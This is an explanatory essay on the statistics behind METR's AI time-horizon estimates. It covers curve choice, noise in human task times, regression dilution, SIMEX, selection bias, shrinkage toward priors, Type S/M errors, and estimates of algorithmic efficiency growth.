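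Barry tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and scoring its predictions for the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because similar tasks from the same family would have stayed in the data. Several quite different curves did about equally well, including METR's own, the Weibull curve and one of the smoothing methods. One curve did slightly better than all the rest, but the data don't establish which of them is best.

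### One slope or many

A logistic curve with a single slope for all AI systems did best on both of Barry's scores. Each system still has its own 50% horizon, but the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for all systems.

Choosing between a separate slope for each system and a shared slope trades bias against variance. A separate slope can match real differences between systems, but it has to be estimated from one system's results, and a handful of strange failures can change it a lot. A shared slope averages such failures over all the systems. If the true slopes differ, the shared slope is biased for each system, but apparently by less than the noise it removes. For Opus 4.6, it lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4. The shared slope predicts best on average over all the systems. This doesn't prove that it is right for the strongest one, but it is a good reason not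 to treat 12 hours as the neutral estimate.

Barry came to the shared slope by way of a mistake in METR's own fit. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software didn't maximise the log-likelihood alone. It maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²,

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty *regularisation* and often add one on purpose, because pulling an estimate towards a fixed value reduces its variance. The cost is a bias towards that value. Here the value was zero, and a slope of zero would mean that a system is as likely to complete a 20-hour task as a 2-second one. Nobody had a reason to believe that.

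The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for the strongest systems, for the same reason as the odd failures did, but tended to lower it for weak ones. Most tasks are too long for a weak system, so the data mainly constrain its curve where success is below 50%, and a shallower curve then reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizons were generally too low for both weak and strong systems. METR corrected the fit by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%.

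In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that the trend hardly changed. That conclusion was fair for systems with horizons of up to about two hours, in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, but it was no longer safe once horizons approached the length of the longest tasks.

Barry then tried a penalty that pulls each slope towards the average slope instead of zero. Predictions for the missing families kept improving as he made it stronger. At its limit, this penalty makes all the slopes equal, which gives the shared-slope curve.

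### Private and public tasks

METR keeps most of the suite private so that AI developers can't train on it, but 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most systems, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

That could be a sign of contamination of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Barry traced nearly all of the difference to five research tasks, all of them public. Opus 4.5 had failed some runs on four of them, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research tasks. The goal in all of these tasks is to get the best possible result on some measure, and Opus 4.6 is unusually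 good at that sort of work. If that explains its scores, they are genuine, and the 40% difference mostly shows how much a few 8-hour tasks can matter when there are few others of that length.

The next table shows Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon under different combinations of curve and tasks. The figures can be calculated, to within a few minutes, from the noise-adjusted horizons and percentage changes in Barry's note.

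| Curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours | 70 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Logistic with 0.5% minimum failure | 11.2 hours | 7.0 hours | 77 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 7.5 hours | 68 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours | 96 minutes | 65 minutes |

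A shared slope and private tasks are both defensible choices, and an analyst who had made them before seeing any results would have reported less than half the published horizon. Barry notes that estimates from reasonable choices generally fall inside METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction, and he considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the curve. Even so, readers would get a different impression from an interval centred on 6 hours than from one centred on 12.

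### Human time and difficulty

All the logistic fits also assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems. They used the shared-slope logistic as their baseline because it was more accurate than METR's usual fit on 11 of their 12 measures.

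Their first statistical model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, so that

log-odds of success = α − β f(log t),

where α is the system's ability and the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). The curve f is a spline that can never decrease, so that longer tasks never count as easier on average, and it is the same for all systems. Barry had also tried splines, but with a separate one for each system, and they did not beat the shared slope. Pooling the systems makes the extra flexibility affordable.

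The second is an item-response model. It gives each task its own difficulty, made up of f(log t), a random amount shared by the task's family and a random amount specific to the task. It also accounts for similarity between repeated runs. All of a system's runs on a task agree in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the baseline's success rates were right and runs were independent. Repeated runs therefore add less information than the logistic fit assumes, and the item-response model gives them less weight.

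In both models, the fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is only slightly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

Part of the reason may be how people spend their time on shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead lengthens an easy task without making it harder for an AI system.

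A flat stretch of f also makes horizons within it hard to estimate. The 50% horizon is the t at which β f(log t) equals the ability α, so a small error in α shifts log t by that error divided by the product of β and the slope of f. Where f is a fifth as steep as elsewhere, the same error in α produces five times the error in log t.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Some of their scores test the horizon itself. At the 50% level, the score adds the same penalty for every failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and every success on a longer one. At the 80% level, the penalty for a failure on a shorter task is four times the penalty for a success on a longer one. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 measures. The gain came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes,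 most of which date from the time of GPT-4, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from noise. For some systems in this range, the new 50% horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so those intervals understate how much the estimates depend on the choice of statistical model.

For the strongest systems, the new success curves nearly coincide with the baseline. The flat stretch therefore barely changes current horizons, though it does change what the early part of the trend means. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons grew exponentially. They found that the abilities α from their item-response model, after rescaling, match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the model's own horizons do. They think METR's chart may record a general ability better than it records time horizons in the strict sense. They also warn that f may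 not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks.

### The dispute over the 80% horizon

An 80% horizon is closer to what a user wants to know, but it depends heavily on the slope and on how an analyst treats differences between tasks of the same length. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post mainly about the shape of the growth trend, Moss (February 2026) argued that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

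Moss distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The *typical* horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of the time on a task picked at random. For example, the system with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1 has a typical 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Suppose that of every three tasks of a given length, one has average difficulty, one is as easy as a task a tenth as long, and one is as hard as a task ten times as long. On 30-minute tasks, the system's chances are 80%, 98% and 29%, which average 69%. The average is below 80% because the easy task can add at most 20 points, while the hard one takes away 51. The average reaches 80% at 12 minutes, which is the marginal 80% horizon. At 2 hours the chances are 50%, 91% and 9%, which average 50%, so both definitions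 give the same 50% horizon.

Moss fitted an item-response model in which tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and concluded that METR was reporting something like the typical horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes.

Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method was closer to the marginal horizon, because it fits the curve to all runs on all tasks of each length, hard and easy, and never calculates an average difficulty. Barry agreed. In the example with three kinds of task, a logistic curve fitted to the overall success rates would pass through 50% at 2 hours and 80% at 12 minutes, giving it a slope of 0.6 instead of 1. The slope is shallower because the overall success rates already reflect the variation in difficulty.

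Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure a typical horizon, but did not at first accept that it was a marginal one, because METR never explicitly averages over task difficulties. This objection has some merit. In the example, the true average success rate on 1.2-minute tasks is 97%, while the logistic with a slope of 0.6 predicts 94%, so the fitted curve only approximates the marginal one. Barry said he had meant only that METR's result was closer to marginal.

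Kwa, on METR's side, also conceded that the 80% horizon had begun as an afterthought and was just the 80% point of the fitted logistic. Barry agreed that the marginal definition was right and had used it in his own Bayesian model, but his 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. Kwa read Moss's charts as showing a marginal horizon of 5 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, about an eighth of METR's 42 minutes. So although Barry and Moss agreed on the definition and worked from METR's data, their estimates differed from METR's in opposite directions.

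Barry suspected that the difference came from the tasks for which METR had only estimated the human time. If someone rates a 5-hour task at 30 minutes, it looks like an extraordinarily hard 30-minute task. Moss's model counted such errors as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. To estimate the 80% horizon, Barry used only tasks with measured times. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model also averages over the spread in difficulty, and it beat the baseline at the 80% level, but it too takes the human times as given. Moss thought that, because the public data include only one average time per task, treating those times as uncertain would produce an 80% horizon that depended mostly on the prior.

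## How does noise in the data turn into bias?

Random errors that are too high as often as too low cancel out in a plain average. They don't cancel when an analyst fits a curve against a quantity that is itself noisy, or picks the highest of several noisy scores. In both cases the noise produces a bias that more data of the same kind does not remove. Both biases can affect time horizons, because METR fits its success curves to uncertain human times, and because most attention goes to whichever AI system has the longest horizon.

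### Regression dilution

Suppose half the tasks in a suite take people one hour and the other half take four hours. An AI system passes 80% of the one-hour tasks and 40% of the four-hour tasks, so its success rate falls by 20 percentage points with each doubling of task length. The tester has only recorded times, each of which is wrong by a factor of two and is equally likely to be too short or too long.

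| Recorded time | True lengths in this group | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | All one hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | Half one hour, half four hours | 60% |
| 8 hours | All four hours | 40% |

The success rate still falls from 80% to 40%, but over four doublings of recorded time instead of two. A straight line fitted to these data falls by 10 percentage points per doubling, half the true rate. A larger suite with the same kind of error would give the same slope.

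In general, let y = a + bx + e, where x is the true value of the explanatory variable (here the logarithm of task length), b is the true slope and e is noise in the outcome. The analyst sees w = x + u instead of x, where the noise u averages zero and has no connection with x or e. In a large sample, the least-squares slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The noise u adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at b × var(x), but it does add to the variance of w. Therefore

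fitted slope = b × var(x)/(var(x) + var(noise)).

Statisticians call this shrinkage *regression dilution*. In the example, the true lengths lie one doubling on either side of two hours, so their variance is 1. The errors are also one doubling in size, so their variance is 1 too, and the factor is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Noise in the outcome, e, makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

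The same errors flatten the line less when the true values are further apart. If the tasks took 30 minutes and 8 hours, var(x) would be 4 and the line would keep four-fifths of its slope.

The formula assumes that recorded values scatter around the true ones. If an expert cannot tell several hard tasks apart and gives them all the same sensible average guess, the true lengths scatter around the guess instead. The covariance of w and y is then b × var(w), so the fitted slope is correct.

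### What a flatter curve does to time horizons

In the example, the true line reaches 80% at one hour and 50% at about 2.8 hours. The flatter line reaches 80% at 30 minutes and 50% at 4 hours. Noise in the task lengths therefore halves the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon by about 40%.

Both lines pass through the average of the data, a 60% success rate at two hours, but the flatter line gives shorter horizons for success rates above 60% and longer horizons for lower ones. A weaker system that passes 60% of the one-hour tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks averages 40%, so the noise shortens its 50% horizon from 85 minutes to 60. The true 50% horizons of the two systems are one doubling apart, but the fitted ones are two doublings apart, so the noise also doubles the apparent progress from one system to the other.

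METR's logistic curve behaves similarly. Tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose recorded times are too long. A strong system that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed, which tends to raise its 50% horizon. When a system fails a long task that has a short recorded time, it appears to have failed an easy task. Such failures flatten the logistic curve and lower the 80% horizon.

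### How noisy are the human times?

Alexander Barry's research note for METR, which compared the different success curves, also estimated the noise in human times. He treated the time of each successful human attempt as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and assumed that the factor's natural logarithm follows a bell curve with the same spread for every task. He estimated this spread from tasks that several people had completed. The standard deviation was 0.78, so about 80% of single successful attempts take between one third and three times the true length.

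Combining n successful attempts divides this standard deviation by √n. With four successes, 80% of the combined times would fall within a factor of about 1.6. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempted each task, but only successful attempts count towards the human time, so many tasks have fewer times to combine.

To measure the error in expert estimates, Barry compared estimates made in advance with measured times for the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, and the errors had a standard deviation of 1.05 on the log scale. This may be optimistic, because METR often relies on estimates for tasks nobody finished, which are probably harder to judge. Korenblit, a data science student who analysed METR's raw data in a forum comment, used a less favourable figure from Barry, that about 60% of estimates fall within a factor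 of 3 of the measured time. The spread in Barry's note implies about 70%. Korenblit also found that extreme human times are more common than Barry's bell curve implies, but using a wider spread for the estimates changed the results little.

The estimated human times are concentrated among the longest tasks. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the current suite that take 8 hours or more.

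The dilution formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If true task lengths were spread evenly on a log scale from 1 minute to 30 hours, their natural logarithms would have a variance of about 4.7. Errors as large as those in the expert estimates, with a variance of 1.1, would reduce the slope of a fitted straight line to 81% of its true value. Between 2 and 30 hours, the variance of the log lengths would be only 0.6, and the same errors would reduce the slope of a line fitted to those tasks alone to 36% of its true value. Shorter tasks help constrain METR's curves, but they provide little information about where a very strong system starts to fail.

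This also explains why the problem seemed minor at first. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that adding independent noise to the human times barely changed the original 2025 results. The best systems at that time had horizons of about an hour, well within the range of the suite.

### Estimating the bias by adding more noise

Nobody can remove the errors from the human times and fit the curves again, so Barry tried two ways of estimating what the result would be.

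His simpler method was to lower every recorded time above 8 hours to 8 hours, reasoning that several of the longest tasks probably do take at least that long. This shortened the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, which Barry took as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks had not caused them. But the capped data contain no tasks above 8 hours, so any horizon above 8 hours is an extrapolation. The cap also doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a recorded time of 6 hours for a 2-hour task.

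The other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more noise to the data. The analyst tracks how the estimate changes as the noise grows, fits a curve to those changes and extends the curve back to zero noise.

In the example with one-hour and four-hour tasks, the fitted 50% horizon is 4 hours. Doubling the noise variance raises it to about 5.7 hours, and tripling the variance raises it to 8 hours. Each step multiplies the horizon by √2, or about 1.41, so going back one step from 4 hours, to zero noise, gives 2.8 hours, the true value. The method works perfectly here because the success rate follows a straight line and the tester knows exactly how much noise there is. A tester who thought the noise variance was half its actual size would go back only half a step and get 3.4 hours.

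For METR's data, Barry created 200 altered datasets at each level of extra noise. He multiplied the human times by random factors, with a narrow spread for tasks that many people had completed and a wide one for expert estimates. He left the single-step tasks unchanged because METR had timed them differently and they hardly affect the results. He then fitted the success curve to every dataset, fitted an exponential curve to the growth of the horizon as noise increased, and extended that curve back to zero noise.

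The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the full suite.

| Success curve | 50% horizon, as fitted | 50% horizon, adjusted | 80% horizon, as fitted | 80% horizon, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic, separate slopes | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 70 min | 76 min |
| Logistic with 0.5% minimum failure | 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 77 min | 85 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 68 min | 74 min |
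| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 96 min | 90 min |

With METR's usual curve, the adjustment lowers the 50% horizon by 36% and raises the 80% horizon by 9%. Both changes are in the direction expected from dilution when a system's horizon is near the length of the longest tasks. For systems before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons but consistently lowered 80% horizons.

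The adjusted 50% horizons are also much closer together than the original ones, but this agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. With a shared slope, the adjustment lowers both horizons by the same 6%, which means the slope hardly changed as the noise increased. Noise should flatten a shared slope too, so Barry may have held the slope at its original value. If so, the adjustment for this curve is incomplete.

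Barry himself warned against relying on these numbers. SIMEX extrapolates from data with added noise to data with less noise than any available, and the analyst must know the size and form of the existing noise. For example, if some experts' estimates are cautious guesses of the kind that doesn't dilute a slope, the method will correct for a bias they didn't cause. One of the smoothing methods gave an adjusted 80% horizon but no adjusted 50% horizon, because its curve sometimes never fell to 50% when noise was added.

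The results also varied widely between individual simulations. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. Reversing a 150% increase requires a 60% reduction. He therefore concluded that correcting for noise might shorten the strongest systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. He roughly guessed that the correction would lengthen their 80% horizons by 20%, with a range from 0% to 50%.

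### Failed human attempts

The calculations so far assume that the measured human times are too high as often as they are too low. The way METR collected the times gives some reason to doubt this. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor to HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's software tasks, reports that people who attempted the tasks could give up if they were making no progress, and had an incentive to do so. METR also generally stopped them at eight hours. Since METR averages only the successful times, the contributor argues, the results will be too low, especially for hard tasks.

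For example, one task might take people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another from 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. If everyone stops at 8 hours, the successful times for both tasks will be spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours and average 4.5 hours. The true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours.

An alternative is *survival analysis*, which treats a failed attempt of 8 hours as evidence that the person would have needed more than 8. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. If the other two would have needed more than 8 hours, the median of all four times, taken as the midpoint on a log scale between 4 hours and at least 8, is at least 5.7 hours, or twice that geometric mean.

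METR agrees that survival analysis would make the recorded times longer, but left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. If somebody gives up after misreading the instructions, the failure is weak evidence of how long the task takes, and counting it would bias the time upwards. Whether to count failures therefore depends on why people failed. In his reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%.

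If accurate, this correction would offset much of the SIMEX adjustment. Raising 7 hours 38 minutes by 28% to 47% gives a 50% horizon of roughly 10 to 11 hours for Opus 4.6. But the two corrections come from separate analyses, and each is uncertain enough that the combined estimate could be above or below the published figure.

The contributor trusted the expert estimates even less than the measured times. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under METR's supervision, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor was confident that this tester had been honest, but worried about the incentive for others to exaggerate. In METR's data, the time for the easy version of the task is 18 hours, compared with 10 for the hard version.

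Yet when the contributor reproduced METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed. One possible reason is that METR adjusted the reported hours well. Another is that AI systems in early 2025 failed nearly all of these tasks, and changing the length of a task from 10 hours to 18 has little effect on a success curve if the system is almost certain to fail it either way. The contributor warned that this might not hold for later systems. Opus 4.6 passes many of the longest tasks, so their recorded lengths now affect its horizon directly.

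Other choices shift the human times. According to METR, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer on average, while hiring the best engineers would make them shorter. METR also says on its time horizon tracker that the times probably overstate how long an expert would need in their own job, because the people it hired knew less about the background to each task.

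If an error multiplies all human times by the same factor, it multiplies every horizon by that factor and does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. He could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

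Errors that grow with task length are harder to dismiss. Suppose the recorded times are right for short tasks but twice the true length for the longest ones. If the longest recorded time were 10,000 times the shortest, the records would span 13.3 doublings instead of 12.3, overstating growth by only 8%. If the whole error arose between recorded times of 1 hour and 16 hours, the records would span four doublings there instead of three, overstating growth within that range by a third. According to METR, Tom Cunningham, a colleague there, pointed out that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could similarly distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

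### Picking the highest score

Noise also causes bias when people choose which results to look at. Suppose a tester measures five AI systems that have the same true time horizon, each with an independent error. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest will be too low only if all five errors are negative, which happens one time in 32.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of the five is 1.16 standard errors on average. To derive this, let Φ(z) be the chance that one error is below z standard errors. The chance that all five are is then Φ(z)⁵, which is the distribution of the largest error, and its mean is 1.16. With a standard error of half a doubling, the highest estimate is therefore about 0.6 doublings too high on average, which makes the horizon look 1.5 times as long as it is.

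A standard error of half a doubling is realistic for METR's estimates, because their 95% intervals have typically extended about one doubling, or two standard errors, in each direction. The intervals for recent systems are wider, so the bias could be larger.

The errors are not fully independent, however, because all systems face the same tasks with the same recorded human times. The error for system i is c + dᵢ, where all systems share c and dᵢ is specific to system i. The shared part cannot affect which system has the highest estimate, so only differences between the dᵢ cause selection bias. If c accounts for a fraction r of the error variance, the bias in doublings is multiplied by √(1 − r). The table shows how many times too long the highest estimated horizon is on average, for equally able systems with a total standard error of half a doubling.

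| Share of error variance in common | 2 systems | 5 systems | 10 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 80% | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

METR has not published a figure for how much of the error is shared between systems. It says only that correlated performance makes the error bars for comparisons between systems "a bit smaller", and it considers it pointless to care whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Some errors are clearly specific to one system. For instance, the five public research tasks lengthened the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 far more than those of other systems. Shared errors reduce selection bias, but they don't make the record itself more accurate.

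Selection bias is also much smaller when one system is clearly ahead. If two systems' true horizons are one doubling apart, with independent errors of half a doubling each, the higher estimate exceeds the better system's true horizon by 0.03 doublings on average, compared with 0.28 if the true horizons are equal.

A constant selection bias would raise every record by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. But if the number of equally able competitors rose from two to ten, with independent errors of half a doubling, the expected bias would grow from 0.28 to 0.77 doublings, and the record would rise by about half a doubling even if no system got better. Running the winner again on the same tasks would remove only the bias from luck in the individual runs. The tester would have to use new tasks to also remove the bias from the choice of tasks.

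## How uncertain can an estimate be before it tells us nothing?

Whether a noisy estimate is informative depends on what people already knew and what they want to find out. They can check whether it is more accurate than a constant guess, how far it should move their prior, and whether its interval separates the hypotheses or actions they are choosing between. An estimate can pass one of these tests and fail another.

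### Comparison with a constant guess

Suppose an analyst expects a new AI system to have a time horizon of about 4 hours, because similar systems did. Her prior is a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of one doubling, which means about a two-thirds chance that the horizon is between 2 and 8 hours. A tester then estimates the horizon at 16 hours.

Let θ be the true horizon, m her guess and y the tester's estimate, all measured in doublings. Let T be the variance of her prior and S the error variance of the estimate. If she keeps her guess, her squared error (m − θ)² averages T over the horizons she considers possible. If she adopts the tester's estimate unadjusted, and it is unbiased, her squared error (y − θ)² averages S. Adopting the estimate is therefore worse, on average, than keeping her guess whenever S exceeds T.

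A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. If the tester's interval runs from 4 to 64 hours (four doublings), the standard error is 4/3.92 ≈ 1.02 doublings and S is about 1.04. The analyst would do slightly better on average if she ignored the test and kept saying "4 hours". If the interval runs from 30 minutes to 512 hours (ten doublings), S is about 6.5, so adopting the raw estimate makes her mean squared error six and a half times as large as ignoring the test would.

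Another analyst may know much less about AI systems. If his prior has a standard deviation of three doublings, T is 9, and even the estimate with the ten-doubling interval is more accurate than his guess.

### How far to move a prior

The analyst doesn't have to choose between her guess and the estimate. She can move a fraction w of the way from one to the other, to m + w(y − m). Writing the estimate as y = θ + e, where e is its error, her new error is

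m + w(y − m) − θ = we − (1 − w)(θ − m).

The error e has no connection with θ − m, so the cross term averages to zero when she squares this, and

mean squared error = w²S + (1 − w)²T.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wS = (1 − w)T, and therefore

w = T/(T + S).

With this weight, the mean squared error is TS/(T + S), which is smaller than both T and S. Statisticians call the procedure *shrinkage* because it pulls the estimate towards the prior. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the shrunken estimate is also the centre of the updated belief, whose variance is TS/(T + S).

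The table shows the formula's results for a prior centred on 4 hours and an estimate of 16 hours. The two-doubling interval is typical of METR's published horizons.

| Standard deviation of prior | Width of 95% interval | Weight of estimate | New best guess | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 0.79 | 12.0 hours | 0.45 doublings |
| 1 doubling | 4 doublings | 0.49 | 7.9 hours | 0.71 doublings |
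| 1 doubling | 10 doublings | 0.13 | 4.8 hours | 0.93 doublings |
| 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 0.58 | 8.9 hours | 1.94 doublings |

The estimate with the four-doubling interval just fails the comparison with a constant guess, but it still gets almost half the weight and removes more than a quarter of the analyst's uncertainty. With the ten-doubling interval, her standard deviation falls only from 1 to 0.93, and her new guess of 4.8 hours is mostly her old opinion. For the analyst who knew less, the same measurement removes about a third of the uncertainty. (Some intervals have no upper limit at all, so nobody can convert their width into a standard error.)

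Shrinkage improves accuracy only if the prior is reasonable. If the analyst is too sure of her prior estimate of 4 hours, she will give too little weight to evidence that she is wrong, especially when that evidence is noisy.

### Hypotheses and actions

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any AI system with a time horizon above 8 hours. An interval from 10 to 320 hours is five doublings wide, but it is enough to show that the safeguards are required, because all of it is above 8 hours. An interval from 7 to 9 hours is far more precise but doesn't show whether they are required, because it includes the threshold. The regulator might require safeguards in the second case too if they are a small burden compared with the harm from an accident, but then the decision depends mostly on that comparison and little on the measurement.

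Often the dividing line is zero, as when a tester asks which of two systems is better and looks for a statistically significant result, a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, showed how misleading such results can be when the measurement is noisy compared with the true difference. They imagine repeating a study many times and calculate three quantities:

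- The *power* is the chance that a repetition gives a significant result.
- The *Type S error rate* (S for sign) is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction.
- The *exaggeration ratio*, or expected Type M error (M for magnitude), is the average size of the significant results, ignoring their sign, divided by the true difference.

Let D be the true difference, taken as positive, and s the standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve and Φ(z) is again the chance that one falls below z standard errors, then

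power = [1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)] + Φ(−1.96 − D/s).

The bracket is the chance of a significant result in the right direction, and the last term is the chance of one in the wrong direction. The Type S error rate is the last term divided by the power.

Suppose a tester compares two AI systems that each pass about half of a 100-question benchmark, and the first is truly better by 2 points. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. Then D/s = 0.4, and the power is 0.059 + 0.009, or about 7%. Of the significant results, 0.009/0.068, or about 13%, would favour the worse system. A difference must be at least 9.8 points to be significant, which is 4.9 times the size of the true difference. On average, the significant differences are 5.9 times its size.

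| True difference | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 28% | 12 |
| 2 points | 7% | 13% | 5.9 |
| 5 points | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 52% | Almost none | 1.4 |
| 14 points | 80% | Almost none | 1.1 |

As a general guide, Gelman and Carlin say that serious exaggeration starts when power falls below 50%, and sign errors start when it falls below 10%.

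One of Gelman and Carlin's real examples is a study of the 2012 US presidential election, which reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between parts of the menstrual cycle. The result was statistically significant, with a standard error of 8.1 points. But polls had shown Barack Obama's support moving by only 7 points over the whole campaign, and Gelman and Carlin considered a difference of 2 points to be near the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have had a power of only 6%. Significant results would have the wrong sign 24% of the time, and their size would be 9.7 times the true difference on average.

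The shrinkage formula leads to the same judgement. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the reported 17 points get a weight of 4/(4 + 8.1²) ≈ 0.06. The best guess becomes 1 point, and the standard deviation hardly changes.

The value of D has to come from outside the study. If the tester in the benchmark example observed a 12-point difference and used it as D, the power would appear to be 67%. Only large estimates can reach significance in a noisy study, so a noisy study with a significant result will always look adequate by this calculation. A large sample doesn't guarantee an informative estimate either. Gelman and Carlin also examine a survey of 2,972 people that linked parents' attractiveness to the sex of their first child. If the true difference were 0.3 percentage points, about 40% of significant results would have the wrong sign.

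Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he wouldn't typically use these calculations himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the 2014 paper had recommended them both before and after data collection. The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting results for significance. If a tester reports every comparison, significant or not, the estimates are right on average, and a reader can shrink each one. But someone reading published claims usually sees only the significant results, and in that case a rough calculation with a plausible D is a useful warning.

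### How fast do algorithms improve?

Forecasts of AI progress often rely on the growth rate of *algorithmic efficiency*, which is very hard to estimate. As developers improve their algorithms and data, they need less *training compute* (the amount of calculation used to train an AI system) to reach the same capability. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year.

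Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated this rate from benchmark scores. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 AI systems. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, log F can fall by Δb/k without any loss of capability, so the yearly gain in efficiency is exp(Δb/k).

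Estimating k required systems that differed in compute but not in algorithms or data. Only three families of such systems had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four systems in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable systems of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6× a year.

Ho and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 1× to 50×, which spans separate 95% intervals for three model families: 2× to 10× for LLaMA, 1× to 10× for LLaMA 2 and 7× to 50× for LLaMA 3.1. The lowest limit, from a Δb of 0.05 and a k of 0.20, is about 1.3× before rounding. Most of the spread comes from k, which ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 and is in the denominator of an exponent. With Δb fixed at 0.3, a k of 0.20 gives 4.5× a year and a k of 0.12 gives 12×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

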